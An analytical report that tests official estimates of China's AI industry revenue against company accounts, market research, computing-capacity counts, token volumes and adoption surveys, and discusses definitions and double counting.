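In 2024, the Guangdong government's *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* set a target of more than 300 billion yuan for the province's core AI industry by 2025, and Guangdong reported more than 300 billion. Beijing announced in December 2024 that it would meet the goal of a three-year AI plan a year early, according to the Beijing government's *Core Output Value of Beijing's AI Industry to Surpass CNY 300 Billion* (2024).

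The next targets require very different rates of growth. Zhejiang wants to reach 1.2 trillion yuan by 2030, which matches CAICT's national figure for 2025 but requires growth of only 11 percent a year. Beijing aims for more than 550 billion yuan in 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026). Under an action plan that Wang describes, the city also aims to pass 1 trillion yuan within two years of January 2026. If it only just meets the first target, it will need to grow by about 80 percent in 2027 to meet the second. Officials who fall behind that schedule would find it easier to broaden what counts as AI than to increase the industry's revenue.

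That is a motive, but there is no evidence anyone has acted on it. Guangdong's figure, which matched its target, fits best with CAICT's.

China's provincial GDP figures had the same problem. For years they added up to more than national GDP, partly because provinces double-counted business done across provincial borders and partly because officials' careers depended on growth. The National Bureau of Statistics took over calculating provincial GDP, starting with the figures for 2019, but provincial AI totals still come from the provinces' own departments.

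Wider definitions are the best-supported explanation for the excess, followed closely by counting firms' whole revenue. Double counting between provinces probably adds to it, but no source allows an estimate of how much, and the role of pressure to meet targets remains conjecture.

### Where models, chips and devices come from

The regional concentration is believable even though the amounts conflict. Beijing had 183 registered large models by late November 2025, and a review by the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission gives 137 for Shanghai, including models from the start-ups StepFun and MiniMax. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou. Wang reports about 40 AI unicorns in Beijing, which is more than half of the 71 that CAICT counted nationwide. Beijing's claim to half the national total is therefore better supported for unicorns than for revenue.

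Shandong, home of the server maker Inspur, is strong in hardware. Haibao News' *Shandong's Intelligent Computing Power Industry Exceeded 70 Billion Yuan* (2025) reports that the industry passed that mark in the first nine months of 2025, while large models brought the province only about 5 billion yuan. At its first-half pace, Shandong's whole AI industry would have reached a little under 100 billion yuan over the same nine months. If that total includes the computing business, computing makes up around 70 percent, compared with 38 percent for the foundation layer nationally.

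Guangdong's factories made 336,300 industrial robots in 2025, 43.5 percent of the country's output, and 15.2 million service robots, or 81.7 percent, according to People's Daily Online's *広東省の2025年産業用・サービスロボット生産量 ともに全国1位* (2026). These figures count machines made in the province, so they don't depend on where companies have their head offices. The province also makes more than 40 percent of China's smartphones.

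Yet Guangdong has only about a quarter of the AI industry's revenue. Most of those service robots must be cheap household machines such as vacuum cleaners, and at an assumed 1,500 yuan each they would bring in about 23 billion yuan. Phones are a better test of what the total includes. China makes more than a billion smartphones a year, so Guangdong's share is over 400 million. Even at 1,000 yuan each, those phones would be worth more than 400 billion yuan, well above the province's entire AI figure. That figure must exclude many of the phones or include only part of their price.

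Chips are harder to assign to a single province. Wang reports that the first Chinese AI chip company to list its shares is from Beijing, but chip designers generally pay other firms to manufacture their chips, and the factory may be in another province or abroad. The designer's sales still count where the company is registered.

A province with a tiny AI industry could still be a heavy user of AI. When a hospital in Sichuan pays a Beijing company to use its model, for example, the money adds to Beijing's AI industry, not Sichuan's.

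## Company accounts and market research as outside checks

Each province has its own definition of AI, so local totals can't show whether CAICT's national figure is right. Company accounts are a better test because auditors check them. The accounts don't add up to the whole industry, since many AI businesses are part of larger companies, but they show whether the size of each layer is plausible.

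### Chips and servers

CAICT's percentages imply a foundation layer of about 493 billion yuan in 2025. Three listed chip designers supply a small part of it. Cambricon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 6.50 billion yuan, more than five times its 2024 level, for the company, which specialises in AI chips. Hygon's *2025年年度报告* (2026) reports revenue of 14.38 billion yuan, up 57 percent, but that figure includes general-purpose processors for ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

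Moore Threads, which designs graphics processors, had revenue of 1.51 billion yuan, up 243 percent, according to Coinlive, a news site. That is within the company's guidance of 1.45 to 1.52 billion, reported in Caixin's *Moore Threads Projects 2025 Revenue to More Than Triple* (2026).

The three companies' combined revenue slightly more than doubled, to 22.4 billion yuan. This is less than 5 percent of the foundation layer, even with Hygon's general-purpose processors included.

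Huawei could account for much more. Its revenue was 880.9 billion yuan in 2025, and it credited AI with creating opportunities for its computing business, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026). Most of that revenue has little to do with AI chips, since Huawei also sells phones, network equipment and car technology. But 5 percent of it would be 44 billion yuan, about twice what the three chip designers earned together.

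Server sales are a better guide to the size of the layer, because a server's price includes its chips, whether Chinese or foreign. Hygon quotes estimates by the market researcher IDC for "accelerated servers", which contain AI chips or similar processors. IDC put the Chinese market at 22.1 billion dollars in 2024 and 16 billion in the first half of 2025.

Doubling the first-half figure gives a full-year estimate of 32 billion dollars. IDC also forecast shipments of 985,000 servers for 2025, up 56.3 percent, which would be worth 34.5 billion dollars at the average 2024 price of about 35,000 dollars. At 7.1 yuan to the dollar, roughly the average rate for 2025, the market was worth between 227 and 245 billion yuan by these estimates.

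That is almost half of CAICT's foundation layer. The market grew by 45 to 56 percent, close to the 59 percent that CAICT reported for the layer. These figures are the best outside support for any part of CAICT's estimate. The rest of the layer would have to come from computing services, data centres, data, other equipment, and chips that CAICT may count both on their own and inside servers. Hygon, for example, sells mainly to server makers.

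IDC's server figures also suggest that its February 2025 forecast with Inspur was too low. The forecast implied an AI computing market of about 26 billion dollars for the whole year, but accelerated servers alone reached 16 billion dollars in six months. The two series differ somewhat in coverage.

### What model companies earned

The model and framework layer is much harder to find in company accounts. Applying CAICT's growth rate to its 2024 amount gives about 91 billion yuan for 2025. Two of China's best-known model developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong and published detailed results for that year.

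Zhipu, whose English name is Knowledge Atlas, reported revenue of 724 million yuan in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. MiniMax reported revenue of 79.0 million dollars, or about 561 million yuan, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). SenseTime, an older company that began with image recognition, reported revenue of 5.01 billion yuan, including 3.63 billion from what it calls generative AI, in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*.

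| Business | 2025 revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Percent of the implied model layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, all revenue | 0.72 | 132% | 0.8 |
| MiniMax, all revenue | 0.56 | 159% | 0.6 |
| SenseTime, generative AI | 3.63 | 51% | 4.0 |
| Total | 4.92 | 68% | 5.4 |

Even this total is probably too high, because SenseTime's generative AI revenue includes computing services for customers that train and run models. Those services fit better in the foundation layer. A chart in 邵永裕's presentation on Chinese AI, *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望* (2026), lists SenseTime among the data-centre companies.

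Two-thirds of MiniMax's revenue came from its own products, such as the video generator Hailuo AI and the companion app Talkie, which look more like applications than models. Excluding SenseTime and those products leaves about 0.91 billion yuan of identifiable revenue, or 1 percent of the layer.

None of the three businesses grew as fast as the 189 percent that CAICT reported for the layer, but sales of access to models over the internet, through an application programming interface (API), grew faster. Zhipu's revenue from its API and open platform rose 293 percent, and MiniMax's from its platform and other business services rose 198 percent. CAICT's growth rate is believable for API sales, though both companies started with very little revenue.

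An estimate from outside the companies is also low. 赛迪智库 put China's market for large-model solutions at 3.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, up 122 percent. If sales in the second half were twice as high, the full-year total would be 9.2 billion yuan, a tenth of CAICT's model layer. "Solutions" may exclude basic access to models, but even allowing for that, the difference is very large.

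### What could fill the gap

The revenue in the table leaves out roughly 86 billion yuan of the model layer. Large cloud companies are the obvious place to look for it. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent sell access to models alongside storage and ordinary computing, so their total cloud revenue would greatly overstate what they earn from models. These platforms also receive some of what customers pay for independent developers' models. Knowledge Atlas reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all integrated its GLM-5 model within a day of its release in 2026.

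Low prices limit how much of the 1.2 trillion yuan API sales can account for. A 2025 Bank of China study of Chinese and American AI, *中美人工智能赋能产业发展的现状、趋势及政策建议*, lists Alibaba's Qwen-Max at 2.4 yuan per million input tokens and 9.6 yuan per million output tokens. It puts use of ByteDance's Doubao models at 16.4 trillion tokens a day in May 2025. At Qwen-Max's prices, a full year at that volume would have brought in about 14 billion yuan if every token were charged as input, and 57 billion if every token were charged as output.

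At that volume, actual sales were probably much lower. Requests usually contain more input than output, and much of the use must come from ByteDance's own apps, which don't buy tokens at list price. Volumes were rising quickly, though, so the May figure isn't an upper limit for the year. API sales could fill a significant part of the gap, but filling all of it would require many more paid tokens or much higher prices.

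ByteDance is also the largest of the unlisted companies that could be missing from the table. The Bank of China put AI-related technology, including recommendations, video-editing tools and services for businesses, at 10 percent of ByteDance's revenue in 2024. That is much more than the roughly 31.5 billion yuan in CAICT's entire model layer for that year. CAICT can't have counted all of this revenue in the model layer, but even a modest part of it would exceed the revenue of Zhipu and MiniMax.

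Zhipu earned 74 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers or private clouds. Such contracts can include a lot of equipment and outside labour. SenseTime spent 2.32 billion yuan on hardware and subcontractors in 2025, equal to 46 percent of its revenue. If CAICT assigns the full value of these custom projects to the model layer, its figure for that layer also includes servers and installation work.

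Sales within a corporate group could also make a survey's total higher than the total from company accounts. When a cloud division charges a sister company for using a model, the group's consolidated accounts exclude the payment, but a survey of each subsidiary's revenue would include it. No published figure shows how large such payments are or whether CAICT counts them.

A broad definition of "models and frameworks" best explains the gap, because the gap existed before chatbots earned much money. CAICT's figures imply about 27 billion yuan for the layer in 2023, when MiniMax's revenue was only 3.5 million dollars. In 2024 the layer was worth 31.5 billion yuan, while Zhipu and MiniMax together earned about 0.5 billion yuan. Most of the layer's revenue in those years probably came from other AI software, such as speech and image recognition, or from development tools.

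A broad definition doesn't explain why the layer grew by almost 60 billion yuan in one year. If the 2024 business had grown by 30 percent, it would have reached 41 billion in 2025. The other 50 billion would have to be new model revenue, mostly at large cloud and internet companies, or revenue that CAICT had previously counted elsewhere. The company accounts support rapid growth in model sales, but not a total of 91 billion yuan.

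### Revenue and losses

Revenue also does not show whether a business is profitable. The two larger chip designers made a profit in 2025, while the companies that sell models made heavy losses.

| Company | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth | Profit or loss (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon | 14.38 | 57% | 2.54 |
| Cambricon | 6.50 | 453% | 2.06 |
| SenseTime | 5.01 | 33% | −1.78 |
| Moore Threads | 1.51 | 243% | −1.02 |
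| Zhipu | 0.72 | 132% | −4.72 |
| MiniMax | 0.56 | 159% | −13.3 |

About 1.59 billion dollars of MiniMax's 1.87 billion dollar loss came from accounting rules that record a loss when a company's preferred shares become more valuable. Without this and some smaller items, it lost 251 million dollars, or about 1.8 billion yuan. SenseTime's result includes a gain of 1.31 billion yuan from disposing of subsidiaries and stakes in other companies, so it makes the company's ordinary business look better than it was.

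Zhipu spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development, more than four times its revenue, and MiniMax's research and development spending was more than three times its revenue. MiniMax attributed the rise in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training models. A cloud company's revenue from training counts towards the AI industry's size, even though investors are paying for it rather than the model's users. Part of the foundation layer's growth therefore depends on model developers continuing to raise money.

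CCID Think Tank (赛迪智库) described the wider problem as high costs and low returns. Companies in China aren't yet used to paying for AI, consumers resist charges, and most application companies depend on individual projects or government subsidies.

Growth continued in the first half of 2026. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). In the first quarter, it made its first quarterly profit since listing, as TrendForce reported in *Moore Threads Reportedly Turns Profitable in 1Q26 but Remains Loss-Making in 2025*. MiniMax's half-year revenue of 116.6 million dollars also exceeded its 2025 total, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

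SenseTime grew more slowly, by 23 percent, but made a profit of 617 million yuan, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

The accounts are also evidence against doubling MIIT's estimate for the first half of 2026 to get a full-year figure. In 2025, second-half revenue was 63 percent higher than first-half revenue at Hygon, 60 percent higher at MiniMax, 26 percent higher at Cambricon and 13 percent higher at SenseTime. If the rest of the industry follows the same pattern, 750 billion yuan for the first half is consistent with well over 1.5 trillion for the year.

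### How much of an AI phone counts

Company accounts are least useful for the application layer, because AI is usually only part of what a customer buys. One company can also work in several layers. 邵永裕's presentation lists iFlytek, best known for speech recognition, under data collection and general-purpose models, and as a seller of AI systems for schools and government offices. Its total revenue wouldn't show how much comes from each layer.

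Xiaomi, for example, makes phones, cars and household devices. It had revenue of 457.3 billion yuan in 2025, including more than 100 billion from its car business, according to Wallstreetcn's *Xiaomi Group's 2025 Revenue Surpasses 400 Billion Yuan for the First Time* (2026). If CAICT counted all of that revenue, it would make up two-thirds of the application layer of about 691 billion yuan. Counting other large phone and car makers the same way would soon push the total above 691 billion yuan.

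A simplified example from the phone market shows how much the choice matters. The Bank of China reported that 71.6 million phones were shipped in China in the first quarter of 2025, so it is reasonable to assume annual sales of 280 million. It also quoted a Counterpoint Research forecast that AI phones would rise from just over 100 million worldwide in 2024 to 522 million in 2027, or 40 percent of the market.

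Suppose that total phone sales in China stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, but AI phones rose from 10 percent of them to 20 percent. Suppose also that each AI phone cost 3,000 yuan, including 150 yuan for its AI features, and that one buyer in 20 paid another 100 yuan a year for AI services.

| What counts as AI revenue | 2024 (billion yuan) | 2025 (billion yuan) | Increase (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
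| The phone's full price | 84 | 168 | 84 |
| Only the AI features | 4.2 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| Only paid AI services | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

If phones were counted at full price, they would account for 168 billion yuan of the application layer, or about a quarter of it. That amount would have grown by 84 billion yuan in 2025, equal to two-thirds of the layer's growth, although buyers bought no more phones than before. If only the AI features were counted, phones would account for about 3 percent of the layer's growth.

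The 150 yuan is the hardest number to find in practice. A statistician could compare an AI phone with an otherwise identical phone without the AI features, but manufacturers rarely sell such a pair. New phones also tend to have better cameras, screens and batteries, so the price difference between an old model and a new one doesn't isolate the value of the AI features. A manufacturer could also include an assistant at no extra charge to keep customers from switching brands, and then the assistant's value might not show up in the price.

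The same problem applies to cheaper products. According to an article on AI toys printed alongside 赛迪智库's outlook, MIIT official He Yaqiong put China's AI toy market at 24.6 billion yuan in 2024 and expected 29 billion in 2025. That is more than 20 times the combined revenue of Zhipu and MiniMax. Many of these toys are plush animals connected to a general-purpose model that the makers pay little to use. The sales value therefore comes mostly from the toys rather than the AI, even if buyers wouldn't have chosen them without it.

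### What IDC and other researchers measure

Market researchers usually estimate what buyers spend, whereas CAICT appears to add up what sellers earn. The two totals can differ even if they define AI the same way. MiniMax earned 73 percent of its revenue outside mainland China, and those sales count as revenue for a Chinese company but not as AI spending in China. The reverse is true when a Chinese company buys a foreign cloud service. A sum of revenues may also count a chip each time it is sold, while spending by final buyers counts it once, as part of the finished server.

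IDC's broadest estimate covers total investment in AI, including hardware. Cambricon quotes IDC's forecast that this investment in China would grow by 25.6 percent a year and pass 40 billion dollars (about 284 billion yuan) by 2027, with hardware making up more than 60 percent. The 2027 figure is less than a quarter of CAICT's industry total for 2025.

The IDC forecast that Cambricon published in March 2026 is probably too old to use as a check. Projecting the 2027 figure back at the same growth rate gives about 25 billion dollars (180 billion yuan) for 2025. But IDC's own data imply that accelerated servers alone were worth at least 32 billion dollars that year. IDC must have made the forecast before the recent surge in server sales, or used a narrower definition of AI hardware.

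The table compares the main estimates. The CAICT amounts come from its percentages, and the server range comes from IDC's half-year and shipment figures.

| Estimate | Period | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| CAICT, whole AI industry | 2025 | 1,275 |
| CAICT, foundation layer | 2025 | 493 |
| IDC, accelerated servers | 2025 | 227–245 |
| IDC, total AI investment | 2027 forecast | More than 284 |
| CAICT, models and frameworks | 2025 | 91 |
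| 赛迪智库, large-model solutions | First half of 2025 | 3.07 |

The figures clearly differ in part because they define the industry differently. Servers are only one part of the foundation layer, and IDC's investment figure almost certainly leaves out most consumer phones and cars. The gap between 91 billion yuan for models and 3.07 billion for large-model solutions over half a year is too large to explain without knowing what CAICT counts.

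Global estimates lead to a similar result. Precedence Research, a market research company quoted by 赛迪智库, put the global AI market at 758 billion dollars in 2025. CAICT's total for China is about 180 billion dollars, or 24 percent of that. Tong's article put China's share of the world market at only 10.6 percent. Applied to Precedence's total, that share would be about 80 billion dollars, less than half of CAICT's figure. The share and the total come from different studies, so this shows only that CAICT's definition is probably broader than the one behind the 10.6 percent.

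Growth estimates also vary widely. 赛迪智库 lists three forecasts for China's AI market, with annual growth of 30.6 percent from MRFR, 41.8 percent from Statista and 47.1 percent from Grand View Research. The forecasts cover slightly different periods, but over five years the lowest rate would multiply the market by 3.8 and the highest by 6.9. A separate series for "AI plus data" in 邵永裕's presentation has recently grown by only about 20 percent a year. CAICT's 40 percent growth for 2025 is within the range of the three forecasts, but the range is so wide that this is weak support.

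### OpenAI and Anthropic

CAICT put China's model and framework layer at 91 billion yuan, or about 12.8 billion dollars. Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at about 13 billion dollars and Anthropic's at between 4 and 5 billion. By these figures, the entire Chinese layer was about as large as OpenAI's revenue. Zhipu and MiniMax together earned about 180 million dollars, roughly 1 percent of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

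The comparison with OpenAI is indirect because CAICT might well count chatbot subscriptions, such as those for ChatGPT, as applications. The Bank of China estimated that American companies get 60 percent of their revenue from large-model products through subscriptions. If CAICT does count these as applications, and OpenAI's revenue divides in the same way, only about 5 billion dollars of that revenue would belong in a model layer, and China's layer would be more than twice as large. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Chinese model companies, and is another reason to think that CAICT's layer includes much more than access to large models.

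Revenue also understates how much people use Chinese models, because they are so cheap. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about seven times as much as Qwen-Max, so a Chinese company charging Qwen-Max's price would have earned only about a seventh as much as OpenAI for the same number of tokens. The Bank of China found a gap of more than 200 times, but it compared Qwen-Max with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost 75 dollars per million tokens of input. GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive, at 30 times the price of GPT-4o.

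## What computing power, model use and adoption show

Counts of computing capacity, tokens and users don't depend on prices as revenue does, so they provide a separate check on whether the industry's fast growth is plausible. Many of these counts come from MIIT, which also oversees CAICT, so figures from outside the government are stronger checks.

### Official computing capacity

MIIT reports China's computing capacity for AI in EFLOPS, or billion billion calculations a second. Xinhua reported that vice minister Zhang Yunming gave a total of 1,590 EFLOPS for 2025. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives a total of 2,185 at the end of June 2026, and *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) gives 2,592 at the end of September.

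王 and 曹 reported that in November Yao Jia gave the figure 2,592 alongside her revenue estimate for the first half of 2026. This is the September figure, 19 percent higher than the June figure.

| End of | EFLOPS | Increase over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – |
| June 2025 | 789* | 5% |
| September 2025 | 1,054* | 34% |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% |
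| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% |

All the totals come from MIIT, and an asterisk marks a total calculated from the following year's total and growth rate. Computing capacity more than doubled between March and December 2025, but it rose by half in the last three months of that period, which looks too sudden to come from new chips alone.

The way MIIT collects its data may explain part of the jump. In *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), Shanghai's economic commission told operators of computing centres with more than 100 standard racks to register them on a national platform by mid-January. If MIIT ran a similar drive the next winter, the December 2025 total could include newly registered centres that had opened earlier.

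IDC and Inspur put capacity at 725.3 EFLOPS for 2024, 谷 reported. MIIT's 2025 total is 119 percent higher, but the two figures come from different series. IDC and Inspur now expect 2,576.5 EFLOPS in 2026, up 87.9 percent from 2025, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, or growth of 89 percent from 2024. Neither company is part of the ministry, but Inspur benefits when customers expect demand for servers to rise.

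Both rates are well above the 59 percent revenue growth that CAICT reported for the foundation layer. Revenue should grow more slowly than capacity because newer chips usually do more calculations per yuan.

### Why the unit matters

MIIT's totals use FP16, a format in which each number takes up 16 bits of memory. AI chips are much faster with 16-bit numbers than with the 32-bit numbers (FP32) common in other computing. Nvidia's H100, for example, is rated at about 1,000 trillion calculations a second in FP16 but only about 67 trillion in ordinary FP32, so it adds about 15 times as much to an FP16 total as to an FP32 total.

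An older official series put China's AI computing capacity at just over 76 EFLOPS in June 2024, according to *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (刘, 2024). MIIT's total a year later was about 789 EFLOPS, but a change of unit probably accounts for most of the difference. The older series tracked progress towards a national target of 300 EFLOPS for all computing by 2025, and *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives that target in FP32.

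The South China Morning Post reported that China's 1,882 EFLOPS was more than 6,000 times its capacity in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, according to 陳's *南華早報：中國工信部公布最新智能算力數字驚人！高出預估6000多倍*. TOP500 uses 64-bit calculations, which are slower still. China has also stopped submitting details of its most advanced machines, the computer scientist Jack Dongarra pointed out.

### Outside estimates of China's chips

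Two groups outside the Chinese government have estimated China's computing capacity by counting chips: Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology. Both convert different chips into the number of H100s with the same total speed. One EFLOPS in FP16 is roughly 1,000 H100s, so MIIT's total for 2025 equals about 1.6 million H100s.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. Its figures imply that China had legally bought or made another 1.2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 2.8 million, including about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad.

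| Estimate | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| MIIT, 1,590 EFLOPS converted | 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | 1.9 |
| ChinaTalk, chips in China | 1.8 |
| ChinaTalk, with chips rented abroad | 2.8 |

MIIT's total is between Epoch AI's two estimates and about 11 percent below ChinaTalk's count of chips in China. This is good evidence that the official total is roughly the right size. However, the two sources are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes much of its data on Nvidia and Huawei from Epoch AI. The uncertainty is also wide, with ChinaTalk's full total ranging from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

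The increase in 2026 is harder to confirm. MIIT's total rose by the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in nine months, while ChinaTalk estimates that all the Chinese-made chips it counted are equivalent to only about 904,000. Domestic production or imports would have had to surge to account for the rise, unless operators also registered older machines.

China's share of the world's AI computing power has fallen despite this growth, which can happen if other countries buy chips faster. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and estimates that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 ended up in China.

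Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3 percent of MIIT's September total. Most of China's capacity must therefore be spread over many other centres.

Horinger's cost also gives a rough check on the size of CAICT's foundation layer. Epoch AI estimates the cost at 6.4 billion dollars, or about 79,000 dollars per H100-equivalent. China added between 650,000 and 870,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, depending on whether the year's total comes from IDC and Inspur or from MIIT. At Horinger's cost per unit, this capacity would have cost roughly 360 to 490 billion yuan, compared with CAICT's figure of 493 billion for the foundation layer.

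The upper figure is close partly by luck, since Horinger's cost includes construction and the foundation layer includes data and computing services. But a foundation layer of several hundred billion yuan is plausible. Computing capacity is therefore good evidence that the industry is growing, but weaker evidence of its size.

Installed capacity can also sit unused. 周 and 唐 reported that racks in Chinese computing centres were 71.4 percent full in June 2026. Even a full rack may be little used. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* found large differences in how heavily customers used AI computing centres, and identified centres led by local governments or state-backed platforms as a particular weakness. The sale of a server adds the same amount to the industry's revenue however much the server is used.

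### Seventeen times as many tokens

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, so the number of tokens shows how much work the models do. CAICT's January report forecast that public clouds would process 2,000 trillion tokens for outside customers in 2025, up from IDC's figure of 114 trillion for 2024. IDC put the actual 2025 total at 1,944 trillion, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI推理需求增 陸企搶建Token工廠* (2026). That is 17 times the 2024 volume and 3 percent below the forecast.

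IDC's count is the best outside evidence that use of Chinese models grew very quickly. But it omits a lot of use, because most of the tokens that cloud companies' models process seem to be for the companies' own apps. IDC gave ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, 49.5 percent of the market, or about 2.6 trillion tokens a day. ByteDance's Doubao models were already processing 16.4 trillion a day in May 2025. By June 2026 they had passed 180 trillion, according to 第一财经's *火山引擎总裁谭待：豆包大模型日均Tokens使用量已突破180万亿* (2026).

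An official national survey of data resources gave a far higher total for 2025, about 21,100 trillion tokens, according to 人民網's *中国トークン呼び出し量、2025年に約2京1100兆に* (2026). It put daily use at just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of the year and 100 trillion at the end. These figures are hard to reconcile, so IDC's narrower count is safer to use. A straight-line rise in daily use would have produced about 18,400 trillion tokens over the year, and the exponential rise that 人民網 describes would have produced less than half of that.

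Token volume could grow 17-fold while computing capacity roughly doubled because the 2024 volume was small and much of the existing capacity was used to train models or was idle. More efficient software also lets the same chips process more tokens.

MIIT's other measure of model use is the number of downloads of open models worldwide, which exceeds 10 billion. This figure is not evidence of the industry's growth or size, because it is cumulative, downloads are free, and one developer's software may download the same model many times.

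### What happened to prices

Revenue in CAICT's model layer grew much more slowly than token use in 2025, reaching 2.89 times its 2024 level. If all of that revenue had come from the tokens IDC counted, revenue per token would have fallen by 83 percent.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model layer revenue (billion yuan) | 31.5 | 91.0 |
| Tokens (trillion) | 114 | 1,944 |
| Implied revenue per million tokens (yuan) | 276 | 47 |

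But most of the revenue can't have come from these tokens. An average of 47 yuan per million tokens is about five times what Alibaba charged even for output from Qwen-Max. At Qwen-Max's prices, all 1,944 trillion tokens would have brought in 5 to 19 billion yuan.

The market researcher Omdia put 2025 sales of ready-to-use model access, which customers mostly buy by the token, at 4.3 billion yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *阿里雲火爆 市占第一名…去年衝上38%* (2026). That is less than 5 percent of CAICT's figure for the model layer. If Omdia and IDC cover the same services, these sales work out to about 2.2 yuan per million tokens, close to the 2.4 yuan that Alibaba charged for input to Qwen-Max.

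Omdia counted another 13.2 billion yuan for services that help customers build and adapt models. Its total for the whole AI cloud market, most of it rented computing, was 56.7 billion yuan. IDC's total was 68.4 billion, according to 新浪财经's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元* (2026). Both totals are smaller than CAICT's figure for the model layer alone, so that layer must include a lot of business outside the cloud.

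According to LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money*, Chinese model companies earn much of their money from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing use, and offer free or cheap access to attract customers. Epoch AI also lists consumer apps, licensing fees and advertising among their revenue sources.

Even so, prices per token probably fell sharply. Zhipu's API revenue roughly quadrupled in 2025, the fastest growth in API sales in the company accounts. If revenue from token sales nationwide grew at that rate, average revenue per token would have fallen by 77 percent. An analyst quoted by Global Times said API prices worldwide had fallen by about 90 percent, but gave no dates. Some of the fall in average revenue per token may have come from free allowances or a switch to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. Token volumes are therefore evidence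 of growth in use, but they can't be used to measure the industry's size in yuan.

### What counts as using AI

In July, October and December 2026, MIIT put AI adoption among larger manufacturers at more than 30 percent (周 and 唐; 陈; Global Times, 2026). None of these reports explains what a factory must do to count as an AI user.

The government's plan for AI in manufacturing, which CSET translated, promotes uses as different as visual inspection, production scheduling and customer service. In adoption figures, a factory that uses AI in one camera to check for scratches might count the same as one that runs its whole production line with AI.

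| What officials measured | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI "penetration" in key industries | Over 80% | National Development and Reform Commission |
| AI adoption in key manufacturing uses | 34.2% | Research centre under MIIT |
| Larger manufacturers using AI | Over 30% | MIIT |
| Larger manufacturers using large models | 10.6% | Research centre under MIIT |

The highest figure comes from Global Times' *China’s high AI penetration offers a new perspective on global industrial cooperation*, which doesn't define "penetration" or list the key industries. The research centre's figures are for the first half of 2026, according to *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (马 and 汪, 2026). *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过1/3* (第一财经, 2026) reports that the National Bureau of Statistics has also put adoption in key manufacturing uses at more than a third. The wording is so similar that the Bureau may be repeating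 the centre's result.

An IDC survey from around the start of 2025 found that 17 percent of Chinese companies were using large models in their business and 42 percent were running early tests. The survey wasn't limited to manufacturers, so the difference between 17 and 10.6 percent doesn't mean that use fell.

Only the research centre reported a change over time. Adoption in key uses rose by 5.5 percentage points from the previous year, a relative increase of 19 percent. This is modest evidence of growth, and it comes from a source linked to MIIT. The adoption rate doesn't measure how much manufacturers spent, because it may stay the same when a factory expands from one AI system to ten.

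### More than 100 million devices

MIIT's total of more than 100 million smart devices shipped in the first half of 2026 probably leaves out many ordinary smartphones. Phone shipments in China alone are about 140 million in a normal half-year, not counting computers, televisions or glasses. MIIT seems to have criteria for which devices it counts, but press reports of the figure don't give them. The manufacturing plan's examples of AI devices include tablets and smart home products, so the total could also include many cheap household gadgets.

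The shipments can't be used to measure growth without a comparable figure for the first half of 2025. They also can't be used to measure the industry's size, because it is unknown how much of each device's price is for AI.
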